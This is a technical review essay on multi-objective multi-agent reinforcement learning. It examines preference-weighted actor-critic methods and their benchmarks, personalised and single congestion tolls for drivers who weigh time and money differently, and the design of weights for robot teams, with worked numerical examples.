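Sharing weights can also give agents a reason to lie about them. In Game20, suppose Row's weight on objective 1 is 0.9, Column's is 0.4, and the trained policies play (L, L), one of the two stable matches, which gives Column 1.8. If Column announced a weight of 0.3 instead, (R, R) would be the only equilibrium for the announced weights, and Column would get 2.2 under its real weights. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem that agents with individual utilities may do better by hiding their preferences. The shared-weights method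 therefore suits robots with one owner better than rival firms.

### Attention over agents

The agent-attention method assumes that each agent's weights are a fixed function of what it observes. Li and colleagues give the example of train travellers, who care most about punctuality when they are short of time and most about price when they book early.

The new part is the critic, which works in four stages:

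1. A separate layer for each agent turns its observation, action and weights into a list of 128 numbers, xᵢ.
2. Three learned matrices turn each xᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are shorter lists of numbers.
3. The critic compares agent i's query with every agent's key, including its own, and averages the values accordingly.
4. Further layers turn this average into agent i's reward estimates, Qᵢ.

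The averages in stage 3 use attention weights, which are separate from the agents' weight vectors:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of a query. If the scaled products for three agents are 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The critic computes new attention weights in every situation, so a drone on a collision course can count for more than one far away. Eight sets of matrices run in parallel, and the critic combines their results.

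Li and colleagues interpret the attention weight αᵢⱼ as the influence of agent j's preferences and policy on agent i's rewards. But training adjusts the attention weights only to make the predictions more accurate, so a large αᵢⱼ does not show that agent j influences agent i's rewards. The appendix also lists the whole state and all agents' actions and preference weights as inputs to stage 1. If stage 1 does use these inputs, information about agent j can reach Qᵢ even when αᵢⱼ is close to zero.

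The actor's update is the same as before, except that the actor no longer sees the others' weights. During training, an agent sees the same observation many times while the others' observations and weights vary. The updates therefore push it towards the action that is best on average over the others' types, as Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires. After training, each agent acts alone, without the critic or its attention layer.

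The method uses deterministic actors, but the existence theorem that Li and colleagues prove for this case allows agents to randomise, and some equilibria require it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that these actors can reach an equilibrium. Private observations can sometimes substitute for randomisation, as they did in Game20 with private weights.

The weights can also change during an episode, because the observations change. Suppose a drone's weights are (1, 0) now and will be (0, 1) at the next step, when manoeuvre A would bring a reward of (5, 0) and manoeuvre B a reward of (0, 3). Step 4 applies the current weights to all future rewards, so it favours A, even though A's reward will be worth 0 under the drone's weights when it arrives. The theorem covers agents that act once, with one weight vector each, so it does not establish whether an equilibrium should use the current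 weights or the later ones.

### Nine environments

Li and colleagues tested both methods in five particle environments and four from MOMAland, a library of multi-objective multi-agent tasks that Felten and colleagues built. In the particle environments, the second objective is always to save energy:

- In **Spread**, agents have to cover several landmarks without colliding.
- In **Reference**, agents tell each other which landmark to go to.
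- In **Push**, agents try to reach a landmark while opponents block them.
- In **Tag**, slow predators chase a faster prey.
- In **Adversary**, agents try to hide from an opponent which landmark is the real target.

Three of the MOMAland tasks involve drones that should stay close to a target but far from each other. The target stands still in Surround, moves in a straight line in Escort and flees in Catch. In Walker, two-legged robots carry a package together and must balance speed against keeping it steady.

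Li and colleagues used four baselines. In the first, agents with private weights learned only from their own observations and weights. The second, MADDPG, is a standard algorithm with central critics, which here received weighted sums of rewards instead of reward vectors. The third, MO-MIX, is designed for teams with one common weight vector and works only with a finite list of actions. The fourth, GPI-PD, is a single-agent algorithm that they adapted.

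In every run, each agent's weights were a linear function of its observation. Li and colleagues designed the shared-weights method for independent random weights, but no experiment used them. The table gives utility averaged over all agents, 128 starting states and 10 training runs.

| Environment | Agent attention | Shared weights | Private weights | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 528.1 | 255.9 | 161.0 | 397.8 (MADDPG) |
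| Escort | 613.8 | 569.9 | 290.0 | 316.0 (MADDPG) |
| Surround | 615.7 | 436.1 | 225.7 | 405.4 (MADDPG) |
| Walker | −25.8 | −31.4 | −102.4 | −99.3 (MO-MIX) |
| Adversary | −26.9 | −64.5 | −160.8 | −61.2 (MO-MIX) |
| Push | −21.1 | −40.6 | −216.6 | −44.3 (MO-MIX) |
| Reference | −51.1 | −67.7 | −109.1 | −66.9 (MO-MIX) |
| Spread | −53.8 | −128.3 | −130.7 | −73.8 (GPI-PD) |
| Tag | −15.0 | −57.8 | −145.2 | −31.7 (MO-MIX) |

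Agent attention had the highest average in all nine environments, though in Escort and Walker its lead over shared weights was small compared with the variation between runs (613.8 ± 90.8 against 569.9 ± 0.6 in Escort). At least one baseline beat shared weights in five environments, narrowly in Adversary and Reference.

In Walker, all four baselines scored between −99 and −103. Felten and colleagues set the penalty for dropping the package at 100 on both objectives, so an agent that drops it loses 100 whatever its weights. The baseline agents therefore probably dropped it almost every time. MADDPG did better in a modified version of the task with an extra team reward, where Wang, Guo and colleagues gave it equal, fixed weights (*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its robots moved forward 75 units on average, compared with 94 for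 the best method. Changing weights may therefore have caused MADDPG's poor results in the experiments by Li and colleagues, although poor tuning could also explain them.

### What the comparison isolates

The drone tasks strengthen the earlier conclusion that seeing the others' weights mainly helped agents learn. Each drone sees the positions of its teammates and the target, and fixed rules turn observations into weights, so with enough practice a drone could work out the others' weights itself. Because showing it those weights adds no information, the gap in Catch between agents with shared weights (255.9) and agents with private weights (161.0) must come from how easily the agents learned.

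It is harder to tell which part of the agent-attention method helps. Unlike the private-weights method, it gives the critic an attention layer and the other agents' observations, actions and weights. None of the six methods uses the attention critic without the others' weights, which would isolate the effect of knowing them. No method gives actors every agent's weights and also trains them with the attention critic, so it is unclear whether agent attention beats shared weights because its critic is better or because its actors have fewer inputs.

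The comparison with MADDPG has a different problem, which is that the methods don't all optimize the same goal. MADDPG applies the weights the agent has when each reward arrives, while the other two methods apply its current weights to all future rewards. Part of the difference in scores may depend on which goal the utility measure matches.

### Hypervolume

Li and colleagues also report hypervolume, a common measure of how good and how varied a set of reward vectors is. With two objectives, each vector marks one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a chosen reference point that is worse than every vector in the set. The hypervolume is the total area that these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

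With (0, 0) as the reference point, the two matches in Game20, (3, 1) and (1, 3), have a hypervolume of 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Adding (2, 2) raises it to 6. The reference point can change which set scores higher. With (0, 0), a single vector of (2.3, 2.3) has a hypervolume of 5.29, which is higher than the two matches' 5. With (−1, −1), the single vector has 10.89 and the two matches have 12.

Agent attention had the largest hypervolume in six environments. In the other three, at least one baseline did better:

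| Environment | Agent attention | Shared weights | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 215.8 | 78.4 | 251.6 (GPI-PD) |
| Escort | 184.8 | 133.8 | 385.1 (GPI-PD) |
| Reference | 749.8 | 784.2 | 763.0 (MO-MIX) |

The differences in Reference are well within the variation between runs. In Escort, however, GPI-PD had more than twice the hypervolume of agent attention but less than half its average utility. This is possible because hypervolume increases with the range of trade-offs covered, whether or not they match any agent's preferences, while utility measures only how well each outcome suits the agents' weights at the time.

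### Why high scores do not show an equilibrium

Li and colleagues conclude that agent attention improves both performance and convergence towards a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The utility scores support the claim about performance, but neither measure tests whether an agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

Average utility can even be higher at an unstable outcome than at an equilibrium. In Game20 with weights of 0.9 for Row and 0.3 for Column, the only equilibrium is (R, R), with an average utility of 1.8. At (L, L) the average is 2.2, but Column can gain 0.1 by switching to R. An algorithm that ended at (L, L) would therefore score higher than one that found the equilibrium. Li and colleagues define the goal of learning as the highest total utility and treat it as compatible with equilibrium, but the two can conflict.

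The problem is worse in Push, Tag and Adversary, where the average includes opponents. Suppose each of three predators gains 10 from a catch and the prey loses 10. Every catch then raises the average by 5, so the algorithm's score would improve if the prey stopped running away, even though that prey would have the most to gain from a different policy.

Hypervolume does not depend on which weights lead to which outcome. Learners in Game20 could play (L, L) whenever only (R, R) is stable, and (R, R) whenever only (L, L) is stable. Over many weight profiles, they would produce both vectors and get a hypervolume of 5, the same as learners who always played the equilibrium.

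### Measuring the gain from deviating

Researchers could test the trained agents by searching for better policies, as Lin and colleagues did for Markov games. Each new policy should use only the information the agent normally has when acting; otherwise, the test would also measure the value of extra information. Researchers should compare the old and new policies on the same large set of new starting states and report the largest gain in each training run.

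Evaluations should also report results for each weight vector. If an agent could gain 50 by changing its policy under weights that occur in 2% of cases, and nothing under any others, its average gain would be only 1, even though the equilibrium condition fails for those weights.

Researchers could check for profitable deviations with less compute and no new training. In the implementation of agent attention, the actor takes its own preference weights as an input. Researchers could feed it different weights, leave the other agents unchanged and score the outcome with the agent's real weights. If the agent scores higher this way, it already has a profitable deviation among the policies it has learned. Even if it doesn't, there may be a better policy that it hasn't learned.

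Researchers could test convergence by saving the policies at intervals during the 200,000 training episodes. If training converges, the gains from deviating should fall towards zero, and the agents' actions for a fixed set of observations should stop changing. Felten and colleagues list convergence to Nash equilibria among the ways to evaluate agents whose utility functions are known.

### Follow-up work

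No independent replication of the nine-environment results appears to have been published by early December 2026. The two closest studies share some of the environments but leave out agent attention. Wang and colleagues compared their own method with MADDPG and two other standard algorithms on modified versions of Catch, Escort and Walker, over three training runs. Xia and Herrmann cite Li and colleagues and use two-objective versions of Spread and Reference, but their agents optimize a single team utility. Neither study measures how much an agent could gain by deviating.

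Xia and Herrmann's results raise a doubt about one baseline, MO-MIX. In Spread, it scored 36.4, no better than the 36.6 of agents with entirely separate critics. They suggest that MO-MIX was at a disadvantage because it had to choose from a short list of movements, while the other methods could steer freely. The same restriction may have limited its performance in the experiments by Li and colleagues, though it was still the strongest of the four baselines in five environments.

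## Drivers who weigh time and money differently

In the games so far, the rewards were fixed and only the learning algorithms varied. On a road network, an authority can change the rewards by charging tolls. Well-chosen tolls can lead self-interested drivers to the lowest total travel time and make their learning more likely to converge. But drivers respond to a toll according to their own weights on time and money, which the authority usually does not know.

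Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, study drivers who choose a route every day. Driver i puts a weight of ηᵢ on tolls and 1 − ηᵢ on travel time, so a road with travel time f and toll τ costs that driver

(1 − ηᵢ)f + ηᵢτ

The travel time f depends on how many drivers use the road. A user equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. The system optimum is the assignment of drivers to routes that has the lowest total travel time, whether or not the drivers would choose it.

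### Marginal-cost tolls on two roads

Suppose road 1 takes time x, where x is the share of drivers on it, and road 2 always takes time 1. Without tolls, everybody takes road 1, and the total travel time is 1. In general the total is x² + (1 − x), which has its minimum of 0.75 at x = 0.5.

Drivers overuse road 1 because they ignore the delay they cause to others. A marginal-cost toll, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, charges them for that delay. The toll is x · f′(x), where x is the number of drivers on the road and f′(x) is the extra time each of them loses when one more joins. Here the toll is x on road 1 and 0 on road 2.

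With this toll, a driver's weighted sum of time and money is (1 − η)x + ηx = x on road 1 and 1 − η on road 2. The driver therefore takes road 1 as long as x is below 1 − η. If η is 0.5 for every driver, the equilibrium is x = 0.5, which is the system optimum.

Now suppose that three quarters of the drivers have η = 0.2 and one quarter have η = 0.8. The first group prefers road 1 until x reaches 0.8, and the second group avoids it once x is above 0.2. In equilibrium x is 0.75, and the total travel time is 0.75² + 0.25 = 0.8125, about 8% above the optimum.

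The toll can still work when drivers differ. On these two roads, it works if half the drivers have η below 0.5 and half above. It fails in the example because most drivers care too little about money.

### Tolls that cancel the weights

Ramos and colleagues' algorithm, Generalised Toll-based Q-learning (GTQ-learning), asks drivers to report their weights and gives each driver a personal toll:

τᵢ = f + x · f′(x)/ηᵢ

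Substituting this toll into the driver's cost gives

(1 − ηᵢ)f + ηᵢf + x · f′(x) = f + x · f′(x)

The weight has disappeared, and all drivers now rank the routes in the same way. At the optimum of the two-road example, the tolls are:

| Driver | Toll on road 1 | Toll on road 2 | Weighted cost of either road |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| η = 0.8 | 1.125 | 1 | 1 |

These tolls are higher than necessary. A personal toll of x · f′(x) · (1 − ηᵢ)/ηᵢ would make each driver's cost proportional to f + x · f′(x), so drivers would make the same choices. The tolls on road 1 would then be 2 and 0.125, and road 2 would be free. GTQ-learning's tolls are higher by f + x · f′(x), the travel time plus the ordinary marginal-cost toll, so drivers pay even on roads where they delay nobody.

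The drivers learn as follows:

1. Each driver reports a weight and starts with a Q-value of zero for every route.
2. In each episode, which stands for one day, the driver takes the route with the highest Q-value, or with probability ε a random route.
3. The system computes travel times, personal tolls and refunds.
4. The driver moves the Q-value of its route towards minus the cost it has just paid, by a fraction α of the difference.
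5. Both α and ε shrink by a constant factor after every episode.

### From tolls to convergence

Once the weights cancel, the cost of a road depends only on how many drivers use it and is the same for all of them. The game is then a congestion game, and all congestion games are potential games. With marginal-cost tolls and very many drivers, the potential is the network's total travel time, because adding up f + x · f′(x) as a road fills from empty to x gives x · f(x), the total travel time on that road. Any driver who switches to a lower-cost route therefore lowers the network's total travel time. On the two roads, the potential is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0.5.

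With few drivers, switching can stop at an outcome that no single driver can improve but several together could. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) gives an example where marginal-cost tolls raise the total cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6. If travel times grow linearly with traffic, the total cost of the worst equilibrium under these tolls can be up to three times the optimum. Meir and Parkes show in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?* that all equilibria are close to optimal when there are many drivers.

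Ramos and colleagues conclude that drivers who use GTQ-learning converge to an equilibrium with the lowest possible travel time. They argue that best responses converge in congestion games, and that Q-learners with shrinking learning and exploration rates play best responses to the traffic they perceive. The proof assumes that all drivers use the algorithm and report honestly, and that travel times are polynomial functions of traffic without random variation. It also uses a static traffic model, which counts every vehicle that uses a road, regardless of when it arrives.

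The step from best responses to Q-learning is the weak point. Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, acknowledge that Q-learning with several agents isn't generally guaranteed to converge, so their algorithm reduces both rates. But in a congestion game, best responses are sure to converge only if drivers take turns. Q-learners all revise at once, so they can fail to settle, like the two commuters who swapped places forever.

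The exploration and learning rates also shrink very fast. With the fastest decay in the experiments, 2% per episode, a driver makes about 49 random choices in total, whereas the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires an agent to keep trying every action. The learning rates also have a finite sum, so the Q-values would settle in any game with bounded rewards. Barring ties, learners on this schedule would end up repeating one joint action even in the matching game with opposed weights, where no joint action is an equilibrium. The schedule alone therefore makes drivers stop changing routes, but whether they stop at an equilibrium depends on how much they learn beforehand.

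Without this decay, drivers may never settle. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) keeps the exploration rate constant in a network with three routes and no tolls. In the only equilibrium, every driver uses the same route and travels for 2 units of time, although splitting evenly between the other two routes would cut this to 1.5. For some learning rates, traffic repeatedly jumps from the equilibrium towards the optimum and then drifts back. These cycles lower the average travel time because the equilibrium is inefficient. If tolls had already moved the equilibrium to the optimum, departures from it could only raise the average travel time.

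Other learning rules can be even less predictable. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites work in which common online learning algorithms miss the equilibrium of a congestion game or become chaotic.

### Refunds

Marginal-cost tolls can raise far more money than the roads cost to maintain. GTQ-learning therefore returns a fraction δ of the revenue to the drivers. For each origin and destination, it splits the returned tolls equally among the drivers who make that trip. In the two-road example, if half of each group takes each road, the average toll is about 1.77. With δ = 0.5, each driver gets back 0.88.

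Ramos and colleagues argue that refunds leave the equilibrium unchanged because a driver receives the same amount whichever route it takes. This is nearly true when a group has hundreds of drivers, but each driver in a group of n gets back δ/n of its own toll, which matters when n is small. The reward formula makes the effect larger because it multiplies tolls by η but counts refunds at full value. With full refunds, five drivers and η = 0.2, a toll of τ lowers the driver's reward by 0.2τ and the refund from that toll raises it by τ/5, so the toll has no effect on the driver's choice.

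### The incentive to misreport

Drivers who report a higher η pay a lower toll. At the optimum, a driver with η = 0.2 who reports 0.8 pays 1.125 on road 1 instead of 3. The driver's weighted cost falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.125 = 0.625. Reporting 1 lowers it further, to 0.6. If every driver reported 1, x would return to 0.75 and the total travel time to 0.8125, the same values as under ordinary marginal-cost tolls.

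To discourage this, GTQ-learning counts every 100 episodes how often each driver did not take the best route according to its reported weight. If this happened more often than random exploration would explain, the driver pays a penalty equal to the sum of the ordinary marginal-cost tolls on the routes it took, and can then report again.

The penalty is large enough to deter a driver who is certain to be caught. A driver with weight η who reports η̂ saves x · f′(x) · (1 − η/η̂) per day, which is always less than x · f′(x). In the example, the driver saves 0.375 per day and would pay a penalty of 0.5 for each day. Ramos and colleagues' proof that drivers do best by reporting honestly applies the penalty to every false report, as if detection were certain. If the probability of catching this driver is below 75%, the driver gains on average by lying.

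A false report can easily go undetected. The personal toll cancels whichever weight the driver reports, so the cost according to the report is always f + x · f′(x), which is 1 on both roads at the optimum. A driver who falsely reports 0.8 and takes road 1 every day therefore never makes a choice that conflicts with its report. If traffic fluctuates a little, the road with the lower cost changes from day to day, and honest drivers who stay on one road fail the check about as often as the lying driver does. Widespread lying is easier to detect because it crowds road 1 so much that an honest driver would leave it.

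The suggested threshold also appears to contain an error. It allows κ(ε + c) inconsistent choices in κ episodes, where c is a margin for chance. Ramos and colleagues suggest c = √(κε(1 − ε)), the standard deviation of the number of random choices, but the formula multiplies c by κ again. For κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 310 inconsistent choices in 100 episodes, so the system would never penalise anyone. Dividing c by κ gives a sensible threshold of 13.

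### Results on road networks

Ramos and colleagues simulated 15 synthetic and real road networks with 1,700 to 360,600 drivers, running each setting 30 times for 10,000 episodes. They compared GTQ-learning with two methods that do not adjust tolls to individual weights. The first, TQ-learning, is GTQ-learning's predecessor and charges ordinary marginal-cost tolls. The second is a centralised tolling scheme that Guni Sharon and colleagues published in 2017. The table shows how far average travel time was above the system optimum when drivers received no refunds.

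| Drivers' weights on tolls | GTQ-learning | TQ-learning | Centralised scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

GTQ-learning's advantage over TQ-learning grows with the spread of the weights, as the theory predicts, but it is smaller on the three real networks. With uniform weights, GTQ-learning was 0.7% above the optimum in Anaheim, compared with 0.8% for TQ-learning. The figures were 1.5% and 2.3% in Eastern Massachusetts, and 0.5% and 0.9% in Sioux Falls. When the system refunded half the tolls, the average for GTQ-learning with uniform weights rose to 0.4%, and TQ-learning was slightly better in Sioux Falls.

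All the weight distributions in this experiment are symmetric around 0.5, which favours ordinary tolls. On the two roads, ordinary tolls would have no error under these distributions. Personal tolls would probably have a larger advantage in a population like the one in the example, where most drivers care little about money. Even so, most of the benefit may come from charging marginal-cost tolls at all. In the earlier study of TQ-learning, these tolls reduced congestion by 9.1% on average.

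False reports did little damage. When there were no refunds, they raised travel time from 0.5% above the optimum to between 0.7% and 0.9% above it, and the check brought it back to 0.5%. The simulated drivers moved their reports towards the truth after penalties, but they learned Q-values only for routes, so the experiment does not show whether drivers who also learned what to report would learn to be honest.

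The results also do not include a direct measure of equilibrium, although each driver's gain from switching would be easy to compute here as the difference between f + x · f′(x) on the driver's current route and on the route where this value is lowest.

### One toll for everybody

In *Scaling Marginal Cost Tolling to Address Heterogeneity under Imperfect Information*, Rosseau, Turrini and colleagues (2025) give several objections to personal tolls. People may not know their weights as exact numbers. Collecting the weights is impractical in a large network and could violate privacy. Drivers may also think it unfair to pay different amounts for the same road.

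Their alternative, μ-MCT, replaces every driver's weight in the toll formula with a single number μ:

τ = f + x · f′(x)/μ

A driver's cost is then f + (ηᵢ/μ) · x · f′(x). Drivers with ηᵢ above μ respond too strongly to the delay they cause, and drivers with ηᵢ below μ respond too weakly. The authority has to know how travel time depends on traffic, but not any driver's weight.

On the two roads, a single toll can be as good as personal tolls. At x = 0.5, drivers whose η is below μ prefer road 1, so the outcome is optimal when μ is the median weight. In the example, setting μ to the median, 0.2, gives x = 0.5 and a total time of 0.75, while setting it to the mean, 0.35, gives about 0.77. Rosseau and colleagues found that the mean was the best value on two roads like these, but their distributions were symmetric, so the mean and the median were the same.

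They tested μ-MCT in simulations with three types of network:

- On **two parallel roads** with 1,000 drivers, travel time was close to the optimum for a wide range of μ around 0.5. Without tolls it was 33% above the optimum.
- In six **Braess networks**, where an extra road makes selfish traffic slower, μ = 2.5 kept total travel time within 12% of the optimum, again compared with 33% without tolls. Smaller values of μ did better still, so the mean weight was not the best choice.
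- In **Sioux Falls**, with weights derived from the distribution of US incomes, the best value was 0.5, the mean weight, but values well above and below it also improved on having no tolls.

Rosseau and colleagues describe large values of μ as small tolls, but only the tolls' effect on route choice becomes small. As μ grows, the toll approaches f, so drivers still pay an amount close to their travel time. With μ = 2.5, the toll on road 2 is 1, although the ordinary marginal-cost toll there is 0. Dropping f from the formula and rescaling the rest would make the payments small too.

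The fairness objection applies to a single toll as well as to personal tolls. Under personal tolls, drivers with η = 0.2 pay 3 for road 1 and those with η = 0.8 pay 1.125, but neither group has a reason to prefer one road. With a single toll at μ = 0.2, everybody on road 1 pays 3, and all the drivers with η = 0.8 take the slow road. If these are mainly poorer drivers, a single toll reserves the fast road for richer ones.

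Under a single toll, the drivers who value time most take the fast road. With each driver's travel time weighted by 1 − η, the total is 0.45. Personal tolls remove the differences that sort drivers this way, so the weighted total is about 0.49 if each group splits evenly between the roads.

### Networks where a single toll does harm

A badly chosen μ can make traffic worse than having no toll. In Rosseau and colleagues' example, the travel time on road 1 equals its traffic volume, while road 2 always takes a much longer time C. Without tolls, everybody takes road 1, which is also the best outcome. As μ approaches zero, the toll on road 1 becomes so high that drivers move to road 2. With a traffic volume of 1, C = 10, η = 0.5 for all drivers and μ = 0.01, total travel time rises from 1 to about 8. This increase has no upper limit, because C can be any size.

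This harm comes from an extreme toll, so it is easy to avoid. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) works out which tolls never increase total travel time on parallel roads, however the drivers' weights are distributed. For μ-MCT, the condition simplifies to μ being at least as large as the highest η among the drivers. Because η is below 1 in Rosseau and colleagues' model, μ = 1 always meets this condition. However, meeting it can mean a smaller improvement in travel time. In the two-road example, μ must be at least 0.8, and the total travel time is then 0.8125 instead of the 0.75 that μ = 0.2 achieves.

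On general networks, no such safe range exists. Brown and Marden prove that if a toll depends only on the road's own travel times and traffic, and improves the worst case across all networks, it must make traffic worse on some network for some mixture of drivers. They illustrate this with marginal-cost tolls and 2 units of traffic:

1. Two congestible roads each take time equal to their traffic. A driver can use one of them plus a fixed road that takes time 1, or use both through a shortcut that takes no time. There is also a separate slow road that takes time 3.
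2. Without tolls, half the traffic uses each congestible road. Every trip takes 2, and the total is 4.
3. Now suppose that half the drivers ignore tolls and the rest count a unit of toll like a unit of time. The drivers who ignore tolls take the shortcut and fill both congestible roads.
4. For the other drivers, using one congestible road now costs 1 in time, 1 in toll and 1 on the fixed road. The slow road also costs 3, so they may as well take it. The total travel time rises to 2 + 3 = 5.

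GTQ-learning avoids this result because its tolls depend on the driver as well as the road. If drivers report their weights honestly, they all respond as if they had the same weights, and marginal-cost tolls are optimal on every network with very many drivers. An authority that does not collect weights has to test its tolls on the actual network. Rosseau and colleagues suggest starting with a large μ and lowering it gradually, or using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new value of μ from the results of earlier ones. With either method, the authority has to wait for traffic to settle after each change.

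### Setting tolls from traffic counts

Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, adjust each road's toll separately, using only the number of vehicles on it. If cₑ is the capacity of road e and xₑ its traffic in the current period, the next toll is

τₑ ← max(0, τₑ + γ(xₑ − cₑ))

where γ is a small step size. The toll rises when the road is over capacity and falls when it is under. The authority does not need to know anyone's weights, origin or destination.

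The goal also differs from the system optimum of GTQ-learning. Jalota and colleagues minimise the sum of drivers' travel times, each weighted by the driver's value of time, which is the money the driver would pay to save one unit of time. In terms of η, the value of time is (1 − η)/η, or 4 for a driver with η = 0.2 and 0.25 for a driver with η = 0.8.

They assume that new values of time and new trips come from the same unknown distribution in every period. Over T periods, the total excess cost and the total excess traffic both grow at most in proportion to √T, so their averages per period shrink towards zero. The excess cost is measured against a planner who knows every driver's trip and value of time. No algorithm can guarantee that this cost grows more slowly.

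Daily traffic can still swing widely around these averages. Suppose road 1 takes time 0.5 and has room for half the drivers, while road 2 takes time 1 and has room for all of them. With the same population as before, the toll on road 1 rises until it reaches about 2, where drivers with η = 0.2 are indifferent between the roads. When the toll is just below 2, all of these drivers take road 1 and fill it to 0.75, but when it is just above 2, nobody takes road 1. The toll rises by 0.25γ on a full day and falls by 0.5γ on an empty one, so there are two full days for every empty day. Average traffic is exactly 0.5 and the average weighted travel time equals the optimum, yet road 1 is 50% over capacity two days out of three. The bound still holds because empty days offset full ones. A population with many different values of time would respond more smoothly.

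Jalota and colleagues simulated Sioux Falls with half its usual traffic and drivers who valued an hour of their time at roughly $5 to $100. After enough periods, their method had lower costs and less excess traffic than fixed tolls based on each driver's average value of time. Tolls averaged about $0.75 per road after 1,000 periods, and most roads were free. A simpler rule that changed every toll by 10 cents at a time performed nearly as well, with 8% excess traffic.

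The model keeps each road's travel time constant, even when the road is over capacity, so no driver's best route depends on what the others do that day. This avoids the hardest part of the drivers' problem. The drivers also know the travel times and tolls and always choose their best routes, so only the authority has to learn. Jalota and colleagues leave congestion games, where travel times depend on traffic, to future work.

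## Teams that choose different weights for their members

A road authority has to accept drivers' weights and change what they pay, whereas the owner of a team of robots can set the robots' weights directly. These weights need to lead agents that each pursue their own weighted reward to an outcome that is good for the team, but they don't have to match the trade-off the owner wants.

### Weights as a design choice

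In Game20, when both players had a weight of 0.6 on objective 1, they could get stuck at (R, R), worth 1.8, instead of reaching (L, L), worth 2.2. If 0.6 is the team's own weight, the team's owner can prevent this by raising Column's weight to 0.7, which leaves (L, L) as the only equilibrium.

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) presents this idea as a general engineering method. The designer assigns each agent a utility function and relies on existing learning algorithms to reach an equilibrium. The usual measure of a design is its price of anarchy, here the team's value at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value. When only deterministic equilibria are counted, raising Column's weight in Game20 improves this ratio from 0.82 to 1.

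Utility functions can take many forms besides weighted sums. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) uses a linear program to find the functions with the best guarantee when communication between agents is limited. For teams that try to cover as much valuable ground as possible, the paper proves that the best design on many communication networks sets each agent's utility equal to its marginal contribution, which is the value the team would lose without that agent.

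If every agent has the team's own utility function, the team's best joint policy is already a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can increase that utility by changing its own policy. Giving agents different weights therefore cannot create a better equilibrium for the team, and can only help by removing bad equilibria or making a good one easier to learn.

### Two robots and one patrol

Suppose two identical robots guard a warehouse, and each either patrols or stays on its charger. The team gets a reward of 1 if exactly one robot patrols. It gets 0 if neither patrols, or if both do, because they block each other. Each robot also gets a reward vector for its own action, (2, 0) for patrolling and (0, 2) for charging, where the first entry is coverage and the second is energy. Its utility is the team reward plus the weighted sum of this vector's entries.

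A robot with a weight of w on coverage gains 4w − 1 by patrolling if the other robot charges, and 4w − 3 if the other robot patrols. It therefore always patrols if w is above 3/4 and always charges if w is below 1/4. In between, it does the opposite of the other robot.

| Robot 1's weight on coverage | Robot 2's weight on coverage | Equilibria | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either robot patrols alone | 1 |
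| | | Each patrols half the time | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Both patrol | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Both charge | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Robot 1 patrols alone | 1 |

With equal weights of 0.5, two gradient learners that both start by patrolling half the time have no incentive to change, so they can get stuck at a team reward of 0.5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give them an incentive to change.

The values of the weights matter more than the distance between them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.7, the only equilibrium is also for robot 1 to patrol alone. Both robots patrol when the weights are 0.95 and 0.8, even though these are farther apart.

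Some tasks do not require agents to behave differently. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) study teams whose members divide their effort between tasks. Suppose two robots have to cover two areas and the team's reward is the lower of the two areas' scores. If an area's score is the highest effort any robot puts into it, the team earns 1/2 when each robot splits its effort evenly and 1 when each robot takes a different area. If the score is the average effort, the team earns 1/2 either way. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that specialisation brings no gain if a task's score never rises when the same total effort is spread less evenly among the agents.

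Agents don't need different weights to behave differently. In experiments, giving agents separate policies no longer helped once their observations were rich enough, because agents with identical networks can act differently when they observe different things.

### How PCMA chooses the weights

Preference Coordinated Multi-agent Policy Optimization (PCMA), which Wang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, learns the weights along with the policies. As in the warehouse, agent i's utility combines a team reward with a reward vector of its own:

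Uᵢ = J + wᵢ · Vᵢ

Here J is the expected total team reward, and wᵢ · Vᵢ is agent i's own weighted reward. The goal is to find a weight profile and a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game that maximize J. If a profile has several equilibria, this definition assumes that the agents reach the one with the highest J, whereas the price of anarchy assumes that they reach the worst one.

The individual rewards are meant to guide learning. Team rewards are often sparse, for example a single point for winning a battle, so agents that learn only from team rewards get almost no feedback at first.

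Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent's planner, a neural network, turns the agent's observation into a probability distribution over weight vectors and draws one.
2. The actor receives the observation and the drawn weights, and chooses an action.
3. A central critic estimates the future team reward, and other critics estimate each agent's future reward vector.
4. The actor shifts towards actions that did better than expected. The measure is the team reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the agent's weighted reward.
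5. The planner shifts towards weights that led to a better team reward than expected. It also earns a bonus when the agents' weights differ.

The bonus is the expected squared distance between the drawn weight vectors, so agents can earn it by specialising or by choosing randomly. With two agents and two objectives, the bonus is highest when one agent always draws (1, 0) and the other always draws (0, 1). If each agent instead picks independently between these two vectors with equal probability, they still earn half the maximum bonus, although neither has a consistent role.

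### When different weights speed up learning

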